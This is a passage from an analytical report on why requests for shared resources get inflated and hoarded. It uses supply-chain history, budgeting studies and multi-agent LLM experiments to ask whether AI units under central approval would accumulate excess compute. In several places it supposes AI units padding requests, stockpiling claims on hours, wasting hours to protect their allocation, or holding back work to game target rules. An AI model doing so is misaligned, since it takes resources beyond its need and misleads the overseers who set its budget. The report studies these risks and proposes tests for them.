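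Phantom orders can't explain the whole loss, because many of Cisco's customers were failing and would have bought less anyway. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, still think phantom orders played a major role in the wider technology collapse that year. Cisco's managers had full power to refuse to buy components, but they used it badly because the orders they relied on overstated what customers needed.

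### Double orders in the memory shortage

AI has since helped cause a shortage of ordinary memory chips. Chipmakers moved production toward the specialized memory that AI processors use, which left less capacity for the memory in phones, computers and servers. In October 2025 Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, described "double/triple ordering" by customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025). Average inventories of DRAM, the most common working memory, had fallen from 31 weeks' supply in early 2023 to eight weeks' supply.

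That same month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the memory maker Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people briefed on the talks and cited in Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025). Escalation in the rationing game leads to orders with no upper limit, like these, and the supplier cannot tell from them how much the customer needs.

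By January 2026, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to curb hoarding by asking customers to disclose who would end up with the chips and how many they had ordered, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. In February, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC warned that overbooking could make orders look larger than actual needs, as Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026) reported.

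None of these reports measures how many orders were phantom, but much of the shortage was clearly real. According to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026), in November 2026 the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expected the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and thought supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028. Team Group sells memory, so it benefits when customers believe this. But if most of the orders in 2025 had been phantom, a surplus would probably have started to appear after a year of deliveries.

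The suppliers' caution also shows how inflated requests can lead to too little capacity. New memory plants take at least two years to build, and an industry executive quoted in ARY News' *AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* said chipmakers were wary of building too much in case the surge in demand passed. A principal who has learned that units exaggerate may similarly refuse to buy hours they do need. The shortage then continues, which gives the units reason to keep exaggerating.

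Buyers of computing power have to make the same judgment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* explains that AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know what their customers will want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much, so at least some principals don't treat every request as a reason to buy.

### Rules that don't reward inflated requests

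The rationing game depends on the rule that a larger request earns a larger share. Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere compared allocation rules in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999). They showed that many lead retailers to order more than they need and may also lead the supplier to build more capacity. Other rules lead retailers to order exactly what they need.

Uniform allocation is one of these truthful rules. The approver gives any unit that asks for less than an equal share what it asked for, then divides the remaining hours equally among the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 hours, and three units need 60 each while seven need 150 each. The three small units get 60 each, which leaves 820 hours, or about 117 for each large unit. The table shows what one large unit gets if it doubles its request while the other nine units ask for what they need.

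| Rule | Unit asks for 150 | Unit asks for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to requests | 122 hours | 217 hours |
| Uniform allocation | 117 hours | 117 hours |

Under uniform allocation, the large unit gains nothing by exaggerating. A small unit that asked for 100 hours would get them but could use only 60. So a unit that wants only enough hours for its own work does best by asking for what it needs, whatever the others do.

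But the rule ignores what the work is worth. A large unit gets 117 hours whether its job is urgent or could wait a month. Cachon and Lariviere proved that in their setting no truthful rule also maximizes the retailers' combined profit. A principal could give important units a larger fixed share, which would keep the rule truthful as long as a unit's request can't change its share. But the principal would have to decide which units are important, and the units would then have a reason to exaggerate their importance instead of their need.

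People respond to the uniform rule, though less than the theory predicts. In experiments described by ZLC, a logistics research center in Zaragoza, Spain, participants ordered what they needed 45 percent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 percent of the time under two rules that reward larger orders. More than half of the orders under the uniform rule were still inaccurate, even though participants had nothing to gain by misstating their needs. AI units might follow the logic of the rule more closely, and an organization could test this with little effort before relying on it.

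Uniform allocation can also fail when the requesters are rivals. Cho and Tang (2014) discuss two retailers that sell the same product in the same market. Even under this rule, one of them may inflate its order because its competitor can't sell the stock it takes. In the example above, a small unit that asked for 100 hours instead of 60 would take almost six hours from each of the seven large units. It has no reason to do so unless the principal ranks the units against each other. An organization that uses uniform allocation should therefore avoid such rankings.

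Lee and colleagues describe another remedy from industry, in which General Motors has divided scarce cars among dealers by their past sales instead of their orders. An organization could similarly allocate hours to AI units by past use, but a unit could then earn a larger share by running jobs of little value, and wasted hours are harder to spot than an inflated request.

The other remedy is a contract that limits how much a buyer can revise its forecast. In a common version, the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later, and may change it by up to 15 percent four weeks after that. The last figure is binding. A unit that first forecast 100 hours could end up ordering between about 60 and 150, but it couldn't jump to 300 on a rumor of scarcity. It would also have to pay for hours it no longer wanted.

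### Stockpiling without exaggeration

The units discussed so far inflated their requests because they expected to receive less than they asked for. An honest unit might refuse to do that, but evidence from a supermarket chain suggests that an organization can have a similar problem even when every request is sincere.

Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied orders for 123 items placed between 2011 and 2014 by 73 large stores of a Chinese chain that drew on one warehouse. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, so a store couldn't gain a larger share by exaggerating. A store that ordered two weeks' supply would receive two weeks' supply, if the warehouse still had it.

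| Warehouse stock of the item | Orders the warehouse filled | Chance that a store ordered it that day |
|---|---|---|
| In its lowest tenth | 36% | 12.8% |
| Higher | 95% | 9.6% |

The stores were about a third more likely to order an item when the warehouse was running low on it. This tendency appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data and was strongest for the items the warehouse most often failed to supply. Bray and colleagues compare this behavior to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so.

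Two store managers confirmed this in interviews. They saw nothing antisocial in it and thought it negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock. This is close to the hoarding argument, because each order had a true and sensible reason, and a fair reviewer who saw only that order would probably have approved it.

The runs had a modest effect on the chain. Bray and colleagues estimate that they increased measures of the bullwhip effect by between 6 and 19 percent, while ordering in batches accounted for most of the bullwhip effect. Because the study measured swings in orders, it doesn't show that the chain as a whole bought too much. The managers' bonuses depended partly on avoiding empty shelves, which gave them a selfish reason that AI units might lack. But a unit that cares only about finishing its work has much the same reason to avoid running out.

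A run could quickly exhaust a reserve of the right size. Suppose the twenty units share 89 hours, and each decides to take 20 because the reserve looks low. The first four get 20 hours each, the fifth gets nine, and the other fifteen get nothing. A principal who sees fifteen unmet requests may conclude that the reserve should have been 400 hours, the same total that separate buffers would have required.

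Showing units the size of the reserve might make a run on it more likely. Lee and colleagues recommend that manufacturers share information about their stock, because it can calm retailers who fear an imaginary shortage. But in the Chinese chain, each store's ordering screen displayed the warehouse's stock, and staff used that figure to decide when to stockpile. Sharing stock levels probably helps when supplies are ample, but it can encourage stockpiling when they are low.

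The chain's software recommended a quantity for every order without accounting for the warehouse's stock, and staff adjusted about 10 percent of the orders by hand. A simple program that orders according to recent sales would never join a rush to order before a shortage, but a more capable AI unit told to make sure its work is never interrupted might well.

Processor-hours are harder to stockpile than detergent, because an hour that nobody uses this week is gone. A unit can hoard only a claim on future hours, and the principal can make that claim expire. If units lose their reserved hours unless they have a job ready to start, they have much less reason to reserve early when the shared supply is low. Money and storage space don't expire, so the principal would have to limit how much each unit can draw at a time.

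### Ordering games with no real shortage

People sometimes hoard even when they have nothing to gain. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1950s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they order from the player above them and fill orders from the player below, with a delay before anything arrives. Players pay for each case they hold and twice as much for each case they owe. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) reports that costs for first-time players average about ten times the lowest possible.

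One reason is that players forget what they have already ordered. Sterman analyzed 44 players and found that they gave orders on the way only about a third of the weight they gave stock on hand. A third of the players appeared to ignore orders on the way entirely. When stock is low and a delivery takes three weeks, a player who ignores earlier orders will request the same missing cases three times. The agent at Andon's café may have made a similar mistake with its napkins.

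Sterman and Dogan analyzed a version of the game designed to remove every good reason to hoard. Customers bought the same amount every week, and all the players knew it. The brewery had no capacity limit, prices never changed, and each supplier had one customer, so nobody had to compete for supplies. The best policy was to order the same amount every week.

Sterman writes in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22 percent of participants placed orders more than 25 times customer demand. In *When Less Leads to More*, an earlier analysis of such a game by Dogan and Sterman, demand was four cases a week, so an order that size would exceed 100 cases. The trouble started when someone ordered slightly more than necessary and their supplier ran out. Late deliveries led other players to order extra for safety, which caused more late deliveries. When the brewery caught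 up, the players had far more beer than they could sell and stopped ordering.

The remedy for hoarding depends on whether it is calculated or panicked. Sterman gives the example of fuel shortages, such as the one after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when one driver waited in a half-mile line with a tank three-quarters full. A limit on purchases should shorten the lines if drivers are calculating, but if they are frightened, it may convince them that the shortage is serious and make the lines longer.

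Sterman and Dogan speculate that the urge to hoard evolved in people as a response to scarcity, and that stress can trigger it. AI units didn't evolve that way, but a language model could have learned the same response from human writing. Only ordering games played by models can show whether it did. Ignoring orders that are still on the way is easier to prevent, because software can add pending grants to the unit's current allocation every time it submits a request.

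### Factories under central planning

Planned economies used top-level approval on a far larger scale. A Soviet factory, for example, needed an official allocation for most of its important materials. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, draws on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. Managers asked for more materials than they needed because they expected planners to cut their requests, which planners did because they expected the requests to be inflated. Factories also stored materials they might need later and employed fixers, known as *tolkachi* ("pushers"), to get whatever was missing.

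Inventory figures fit this account. A factory that trusts its suppliers can keep few materials on hand, while one that struggles to sell its products will have many finished goods. In *The Socialist System* (1992), Kornai compared manufacturers' stocks of materials and finished goods in the early 1980s. Soviet firms held about three times as much in materials as in finished goods, and Hungarian firms about six times as much. In the United States, Britain and Japan, the two stocks were roughly equal.

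The ratio of materials to finished goods in stock is an indirect measure of hoarding. When buyers take whatever they can find, stocks of finished goods will be low, so the ratio will be high even if factories hold ordinary amounts of materials. Soft budgets also contributed.

Soviet planners could refuse any request and could in principle see the total, but factories still hoarded. This is strong evidence that formal approval isn't enough to prevent hoarding. It is weaker evidence that approved totals grow out of control, because the planners could distribute only what the economy produced. The main result was poor allocation, with materials sitting in one factory while another waited for them.

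An organization of AI units can supply resources much faster than Soviet industry could. A factory that ran out of steel might have to wait months for more, so it made sense to stockpile it. If a unit can get hours from a shared reserve within minutes, and believes they will be there, it has little reason to hold its own. Past experience is the best basis for that belief, so the principal could record how long urgent requests take to fill and include the figure on the request form. A unit that asks for a 20-hour buffer when the typical wait is five minutes would then have to explain why.

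## What do groups of AI agents do with a shared resource?

A shared reserve can replace separate hoards only if the units leave something in it. Since the GovSim experiment in 2024, researchers have tested whether language models do this. Most groups of agents in GovSim failed to preserve a renewable resource. In newer experiments, some groups took too much and others left capacity idle.

### Four agents and a shared battery

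*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) studied four copies of the same model that shared an energy reserve. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours every night and produced a surplus of 7.25 every day. It could store the surplus in its own battery, give some to the reserve, switch off part of its demand, or draw on the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level but not each other's actions, and they couldn't communicate. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they didn't ask any agent to preserve the reserve.

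An agent that stored its whole surplus still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, so four such agents needed 11. The reserve grew back each day, fastest when it was half full. The researchers changed only the regrowth rate between versions of the experiment, and ran ten 24-round trials of each version with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

| Most the reserve could regrow in a day | Demand on it | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
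|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | None |
| 11.00 | 11 | Less than 1% |
| 10.00 | 11 | 13–36%, depending on the model |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39–58%, depending on the model |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could keep up with demand, but when it regrew most slowly, they ran it down to almost nothing in 29 of 30 trials.

Each agent was only slightly over the limit. The reserve held 60 kilowatt-hours when full and started with 30. If the agents together draw 11 a night in the slowest version, and the battery doesn't wear out, the reserve falls to about 20 after five nights and 2 after nine, and is empty on the tenth. The decline speeds up because a smaller reserve regrows less. If each agent gave up 5 percent of its nightly demand, drawing 2.25 instead of 2.75, the reserve would last indefinitely. The real agents took 14 to 20 rounds on average to empty it, so they held back or contributed a little,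 but not enough to sustain it.

The experiment resembles the hoarding argument because no agent could request more than it needed to cover its own demand that night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have preserved the reserve under the same rules. Self-interested players could also have preserved it if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but at 90 percent they would have drained it, much as the models did. The agents therefore behaved as if they were slightly too impatient, though the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was impatience, poor planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 percent, but the other two models did not clearly improve.

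But the agents used the energy they took, so they overused the reserve without hoarding it. Processor-hours also don't regrow as the reserve does. An organization that uses 10 percent too many this week spends extra money but doesn't reduce the number it can buy next week.

### More requests than places

Mori and Johnson (February 2026) tested a simpler situation in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it made no request and there wasn't enough. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and how many had asked in recent rounds. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds.

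With four agents and two places, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8 percent. Four agents flipping coins would have exceeded it in 31 percent.

The agents may have overloaded the resource simply because they asked too often. Mori and Johnson think that the agents reasoned alike about the same history, so their requests spiked at the same time, but their results don't establish this. In the groups of three agents that all had the same personality prompt, their measure of diversity was between 2.88 and 2.98, where 3 means that the agents' choices were uncorrelated. Overload can also happen without correlated requests. If four agents each make a request in 74 percent of rounds, independently of one another, they exceed a capacity of two in about 72 percent of rounds.

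How often agents asked for the resource depended heavily on their instructions. With three agents and one place, groups told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, about the same as agents choosing at random with the right probability. Groups told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 percent.

The comparison of model sizes is weak because the runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The published figures for the large-model runs with four agents are also hard to reconcile. These runs had two places, so an overload took at least three requests. At the reported overload rate of 72.5 percent, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from these runs in a category whose members did so in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

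### Hundreds of strategies

The trial with the most agents, also from February 2026, is reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game and then write it as a program. Half the strategies were for a selfish player and half for one that cares about the group. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256, with no live decisions by a model.

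In one game, players harvest a shared stock either intensively or with restraint. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, the stock is permanently depleted. In a second game, players choose whether to contribute to a public good. In a third, they choose whether to help prevent a disaster, which happens unless enough of them contribute.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each ran one model with one attitude and tended to copy users who scored higher. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0 percent is the worst possible result and 100 percent is the best.

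| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish strategies. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better partly because some of them consist entirely of cooperative users, who do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely cooperative, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

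Groups sometimes did poorly even when no strategy was selfish. When Gemini's strategies for the shared stock were all written for the good of the group, groups of 64 still achieved only about half of what was possible. Claude's and GPT's cooperative strategies did well in groups of every size.

The simulation assumes that people copy whatever scores best, and the researchers asked for the selfish strategies. It is therefore evidence about what selection could do, not about how units normally behave. An organization would create similar pressure if it judged each unit only by its own results and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best.

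### An idle server next to a crowded one

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found that AI agents often leave useful capacity unclaimed (*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, November 2026). This suggests that agents don't generally take as much as they can.

In the experiment, 16 agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then run six jobs per round. Server B could run two jobs per round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed Server A as unavailable after the server had recovered.

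Agents mostly believed the report. In a controlled version, 12 agents still had jobs left when A recovered. Given either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. A short explanation that A could recover helped a great deal, and in one version it reduced the share of jobs that Luna's agents failed to finish from 61 to 7 percent.

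The researchers then tested what happens once agents know about the extra capacity. With nine jobs and one round left, they showed every agent a true record of a job that A had just completed. The best result was eight jobs, six on A and two on B.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs, as in the first row. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to B and completed 4.9 on average, close to the last row. No model reached 7.4, the best average nine agents can achieve if each chooses independently with the same probability.

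Agents that were about to miss their deadlines ignored a working server, in the first test because a report led them to expect nothing from it and in the second because another server looked better. This counts against a general tendency to request too much. It doesn't rule out padding, because each agent had one job and could make only one request per round, so none could have asked for more than it needed.

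Poorly distributed requests could still cause an organization to buy too much capacity. Someone who managed only server A would see nine requests for six places and conclude that it was three places short. But the two servers together were only one place short. If managers bought capacity to match the line at each server, they would buy three places to meet a shortage of one.

### Can similar agents cause both problems?

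Ezaki and colleagues tested whether similarity between agents caused the crowding. They repeated the last round but added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt. In some groups, all nine agents got the same number, and in others, each got a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall, so only the grouping differed.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
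|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Different numbers helped both models, although total requests to each server hardly changed. The agents had been crowding because they had the same information and responded to it the same way. The numbers made no difference to Haiku, and Luna's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

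The same similarity could also contribute to overuse, but it doesn't by itself make a group ask for too much. Suppose each of N units requests an extra processor-hour with probability p, and the correlation between any two units' decisions is ρ. Mori and Johnson give the variance of the total as

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For twenty units that each ask half the time:

| Correlation | Average extra hours requested | Typical variation |
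|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The average is ten hours in every row. Identical units request twenty hours in some weeks and none in others. Similarity therefore causes both shortages and idle capacity, but it causes a lasting surplus only if the organization keeps what it bought at the peak, as in the bullwhip effect.

Similar units can also share a bias, and then their errors don't cancel. If twenty copies of one model each guess 20 hours too high, the organization ends up with 400 extra hours, and it runs short if they all guess too low. The direction of the bias depends on the model and the situation. For example, four models crowded onto server A, while Gemini leaned toward B.

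Four different models that each tried to cover their own demand would have drained the battery in much the same way, so the models' similarity isn't needed to explain the drain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, and their results therefore don't show whether similarity made it worse.

When agents make the same choice because they are similar, giving them more information may not help. Haiku's agents all chose A even when the researchers told them that nine of them were competing. Giving agents different roles works better, and an approver who sees every request can do this by sending seven jobs to A and two to B. Central approval can therefore help without refusing any requests.

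### Ordering along a supply chain

AI agents have also played the Beer Game, the four-player ordering exercise from the previous section. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put one model in all four positions and ran each 25-week game 30 times (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, May 2026).

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | If all see current customer demand | With a spending limit |
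|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | −18% | −25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | −25% | −41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | −7% | −3% or −22% |

GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower than those of student teams playing the same game, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 percent lower. But the results varied widely between identical games. Even when customers bought four cases every week, Qwen's orders differed from run to run, most of all for the distributor and the factory. Taking the most common answer out of 100 tries didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

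The spending limit is the closest thing to a hard cap in these experiments. It restricted an agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. This was generous, but it still blocked the panic orders that did the most damage, without anyone having to judge individual orders. It is unclear how much the limit helps a model that already plays well, because Long and colleagues give the saving for Qwen as 3 percent in one place and 22 percent in another.

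More information helped in some cases and hurt in others. A five-week history of demand, with an analysis of its ups and downs, cut the costs incurred by an older model, GPT-4o mini, by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels helped little and often made orders swing more.

In April, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*: when agents could see each other's stock, average order variance fell by 31 to 56 percent. The study used DeepSeek and GPT models, with customer demand that followed a known, stable pattern. Without this information about stock, order variance still rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, while a simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant increase. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, which may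 explain the conflict. The Chinese supermarkets described earlier also used stock information to decide when to stockpile, so an organization should test the effect before showing its units how much is left in a shared reserve.

Similarity can help agents that supply one another in a chain, because they benefit from being predictable, whereas agents that compete for the same server need to behave differently from one another. Long and colleagues trained one shared version of Qwen on the experience of all four positions in a chain, and average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

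Agents can also become more predictable by describing how their plans might change. The *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2025) had each agent tell its neighbors what it was ordering and how that order would change if conditions did. For example, an agent might say that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10 percent. In the Beer Game, this reduced total cost by 41.8 percent, from $7,300 to $4,251, compared with agents that shared only their orders and reasons. A principal who asked each unit for several alternative budgets would get similar information.

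The test used an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and ran only three to five trials per version. The protocol was also less effective when agents competed for a resource. In a game with 12 fishing companies, the protocol kept the fish population above a critical level for two more seasons but didn't prevent the collapse.

### What a direct test would look like

The hoarding argument depends on three features that are missing or limited in these experiments. None includes an approver who reads a unit's reason and can refuse its request. The battery filled requests automatically, server A chose among jobs by lottery, and suppliers in the Beer Game shipped whatever they had. The agents also had no standing budgets, so receiving something in one round didn't entitle them to it in the next. Most agents had little history to build on: those with the battery saw only its current state, and those with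 the two servers had at most four rounds.

A direct test could use the earlier example of twenty units over 52 simulated weeks. The experimenter would write the jobs and would therefore know the true need, which could average 100 hours per unit and vary by about ten hours from week to week. Every unit would have instructions to finish its jobs and give true reasons for its requests. Each grant would become the unit's baseline. The experimenter would then compare four versions:

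| What the approver can do | What the hoarding argument predicts |
|---|---|
| See one request and its reason, then grant, reduce or refuse it | The total grows well beyond need |
| Also see the organization's total and each unit's past use | The total grows slowly or not at all |
| See one request at a time, under a hard cap of 2,089 hours | The total stays within the cap, but some units may have too much and others too little |
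| Nothing, because every request is granted automatically | The total grows fastest |

Defenders of top-level approval would expect the total in the first version to stay close to need. If it grew almost as fast as in the last version, the power to refuse would be of little use to an approver who couldn't see the total.

The experimenter would also have to check that the requests were reasonable. Independent reviewers could judge a sample, one request at a time, without knowing how much the unit really needed. If they rejected most of the padded requests, a large surplus would only mean that the approver had been careless. The experimenter would need to count separately the hours that units held while others waited.

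Ten runs of each version would involve 41,600 weekly requests and 31,200 approval decisions. That is 72,800 decisions, not many more than the 64,302 that Ezaki and colleagues collected. If the final total typically varied by 200 hours between runs, the estimated difference between two versions would be accurate to within about 90 hours. The predicted surplus in the earlier example was 889 hours beyond a sensible reserve, so ten runs should be enough to detect an effect a third as large.

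Further runs could vary the number of units and replace some copies of the model with other models to measure how much similarity matters. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups did worse, and Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Flint and others in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that also found effects of group size. A few runs should use a human approver, since people tire over a long series of requests and an AI may not. The experimenter could also halve some units' work after 26 weeks and see whether they give up the hours they no longer need.

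## Do allocations come down again?

An allocation that grew for a good reason becomes a hoard if it remains after the reason has gone. If a unit's work doubles for a month, an approver may rightly double its hours, but someone has to notice when the work shrinks and take the extra hours back. Even an honest unit may not offer them back, because it can't be sure the work won't return.

Ratcheting is the tendency of allocations to rise more easily than they fall. It happens because approvers require different evidence for increases and cuts. A unit that wants more hours has to show that it ran short, but an approver who wants to cut them has to show that the unit won't need them later, which one quiet week can't establish. Suppose a unit's use typically varies by ten hours from week to week, and its average falls from 100 hours to 95. The approver needs about 16 weeks of logs to be fairly sure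 that the drop isn't chance, yet a single week at 125 hours may be enough for an increase. Statistically, one busy week is no better evidence than one quiet week, but approvers accept it more readily because a shortage does more harm than a surplus.

### A baseline that only rises

Allocations ratchet up even if no unit pads its requests. In the first case below, a unit's weekly use follows a bell curve around 100 hours with a standard deviation of ten, and the approver sets the baseline at the highest use so far. In the second, use starts at 100 hours and moves up or down each week from the previous week's level, typically by five hours, so changes persist.

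| Weeks | Expected baseline if use varies around 100 | Expected baseline if changes last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 106 |
| 12 | 116 | 111 |
| 50 | 122 | 125 |

In the first case, average use never changes, but after 50 weeks the baseline is 22 hours above that average. Twenty such units would hold about 2,450 hours, slightly more than if each had asked for a 20-hour buffer at the start, although none of them ever asked for one. The rise slows down because after 50 weeks, the next week has only a one-in-51 chance of setting a record. Even after ten years the baseline would be about 130 hours, so random variation in steady work can't explain runaway growth.

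In the second case, the baseline climbs faster later on. Some units' work grows and others' shrinks. The average across many units is still 100, but the units whose work has shrunk keep the hours from their busiest period. Finished projects are therefore a better place to look for hoarded hours than steady ones.

### Two kinds of ratchet

Economists often use the word for something else. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed an enterprise whose output target rises when it performs well. In the basic version, next year's target is a weighted average of this year's output and this year's target, plus any planned growth:

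next target = b × output + (1 − b) × target + growth

If b is one half, an output of 120 against a target of 100 raises the next year's target to 110, before any growth. Suppose the manager earns $1 for each unit of output above the target. One more unit earns $1 now, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The increases add up to one full unit, so a manager who values future bonuses as much as present ones gains nothing. At an interest rate r, the manager keeps a fraction r/(r + b) of the bonus, which is 17 cents of each dollar when r is 10 percent.

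Some managers respond by reducing their effort. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that retail store managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target.

If the same equation sets a unit's allocation from its past use, the unit has an incentive to use more, not less. For each hour it leaves unused, it loses half an hour the next week, a quarter of an hour the week after, and so on, for a total of one hour.

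| Rule | What a unit that plans ahead gains by doing |
|---|---|
| Output target follows past output | Holding back work in good weeks |
| Allocation follows past use | Using up its hours, even on work of little value |
| Allocation never falls | Having one very busy week, after which it can safely leave hours idle |

If allocations can come down, a unit has a reason to burn hours every week to keep its allocation. A baseline that never falls avoids this problem, but it is wasteful.

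An AI unit responds to these incentives only if its goals extend to later weeks and it knows the rule. A unit told to finish this week's jobs, with no memory of how the approver sets allocations, has no reason to hold back work or waste hours. A unit that keeps notes on past grants, or whose training rewards results over many weeks, could learn to do either.

### Last year's budget plus a little

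*A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), by Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky, is the classic study of how past budgets shape later ones. They fitted simple equations to the budgets of 56 nondefense US agencies from 1947 to 1963. Typically, an agency requested a roughly fixed percentage of what it had received the year before, and Congress granted a roughly fixed percentage of the request. The equations fitted most agencies closely. In this incremental budgeting, reviewers take last year's amount as given and argue about the change. UNCW's course notes, *Public Budgeting, PLS 492-503*, describe the usual strategy as protecting the base and asking for a fair share of any increase.

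Incremental budgets can grow even if the approver cuts every request. An agency that asks for 10 percent more each year and gets 95 percent of its request grows by 4.5 percent a year, or 55 percent in a decade. But if it asks for only 5 percent more, the same cut shrinks its budget slightly.

Later critics questioned what the close fit proved. In 1973, Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp studied the Atomic Energy Commission and found that individual programs gained and lost funding while the total stayed steadier. John Wanat argued in 1974 that similar correlations could arise even if officials didn't decide in the way the theory described. A simple example supports Wanat. If twenty units have allocations spaced evenly from 50 to 1,000 hours, and each allocation then changes at random by up to 20 percent in either direction, the old and new allocations have a correlation of about 0.97, although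 cuts are as common as increases.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that most yearly changes in US budgets were small, but that very large ones, including cuts, were much more common than a bell curve would predict. This is better evidence that budgets usually stay close to their previous level than that they only rise.

### Do budgets rise more than they fall?

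A better test compares how budgets change after a result above budget and after a result the same amount below it. Andrew Leone and Steve Rock did this inside a company in 2002. *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) reports that Leone and Rock found budgets responded more to favorable results than to unfavorable ones. These were earnings budgets, so the finding concerns Weitzman's kind of ratchet. The uneven response may also have been sensible, because accountants tend to record losses early and gains only as they arrive, which makes a bad year more likely than a good one to be a one-time event.

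Lee and Plummer (2007), in *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, examined 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. Overspending raised later budgets by more than equal underspending reduced them. The difference was greatest for non-teaching costs, and larger in districts with less competition or less voter influence. These districts come closer to AI units with allocations, though some of the overspending may have reflected lasting needs.

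A study of the 50 largest US cities, *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025), measures the asymmetry, again for revenue. When a city took in 1 percent more than it had budgeted, its next budget rose by 0.59 percent on average, but when it took in 1 percent less, the next budget fell by only 0.21 percent.

When the two rates are applied to the unit whose use varies around 100 hours, its baseline settles only about 4 or 5 percent above average use. The baseline rises at first, but the higher it gets, the more often use falls below it, until the small cuts are frequent enough to offset the larger increases. Without cuts, the baseline reaches 22 percent above average use in 50 weeks, so even slow cuts greatly reduce the surplus.

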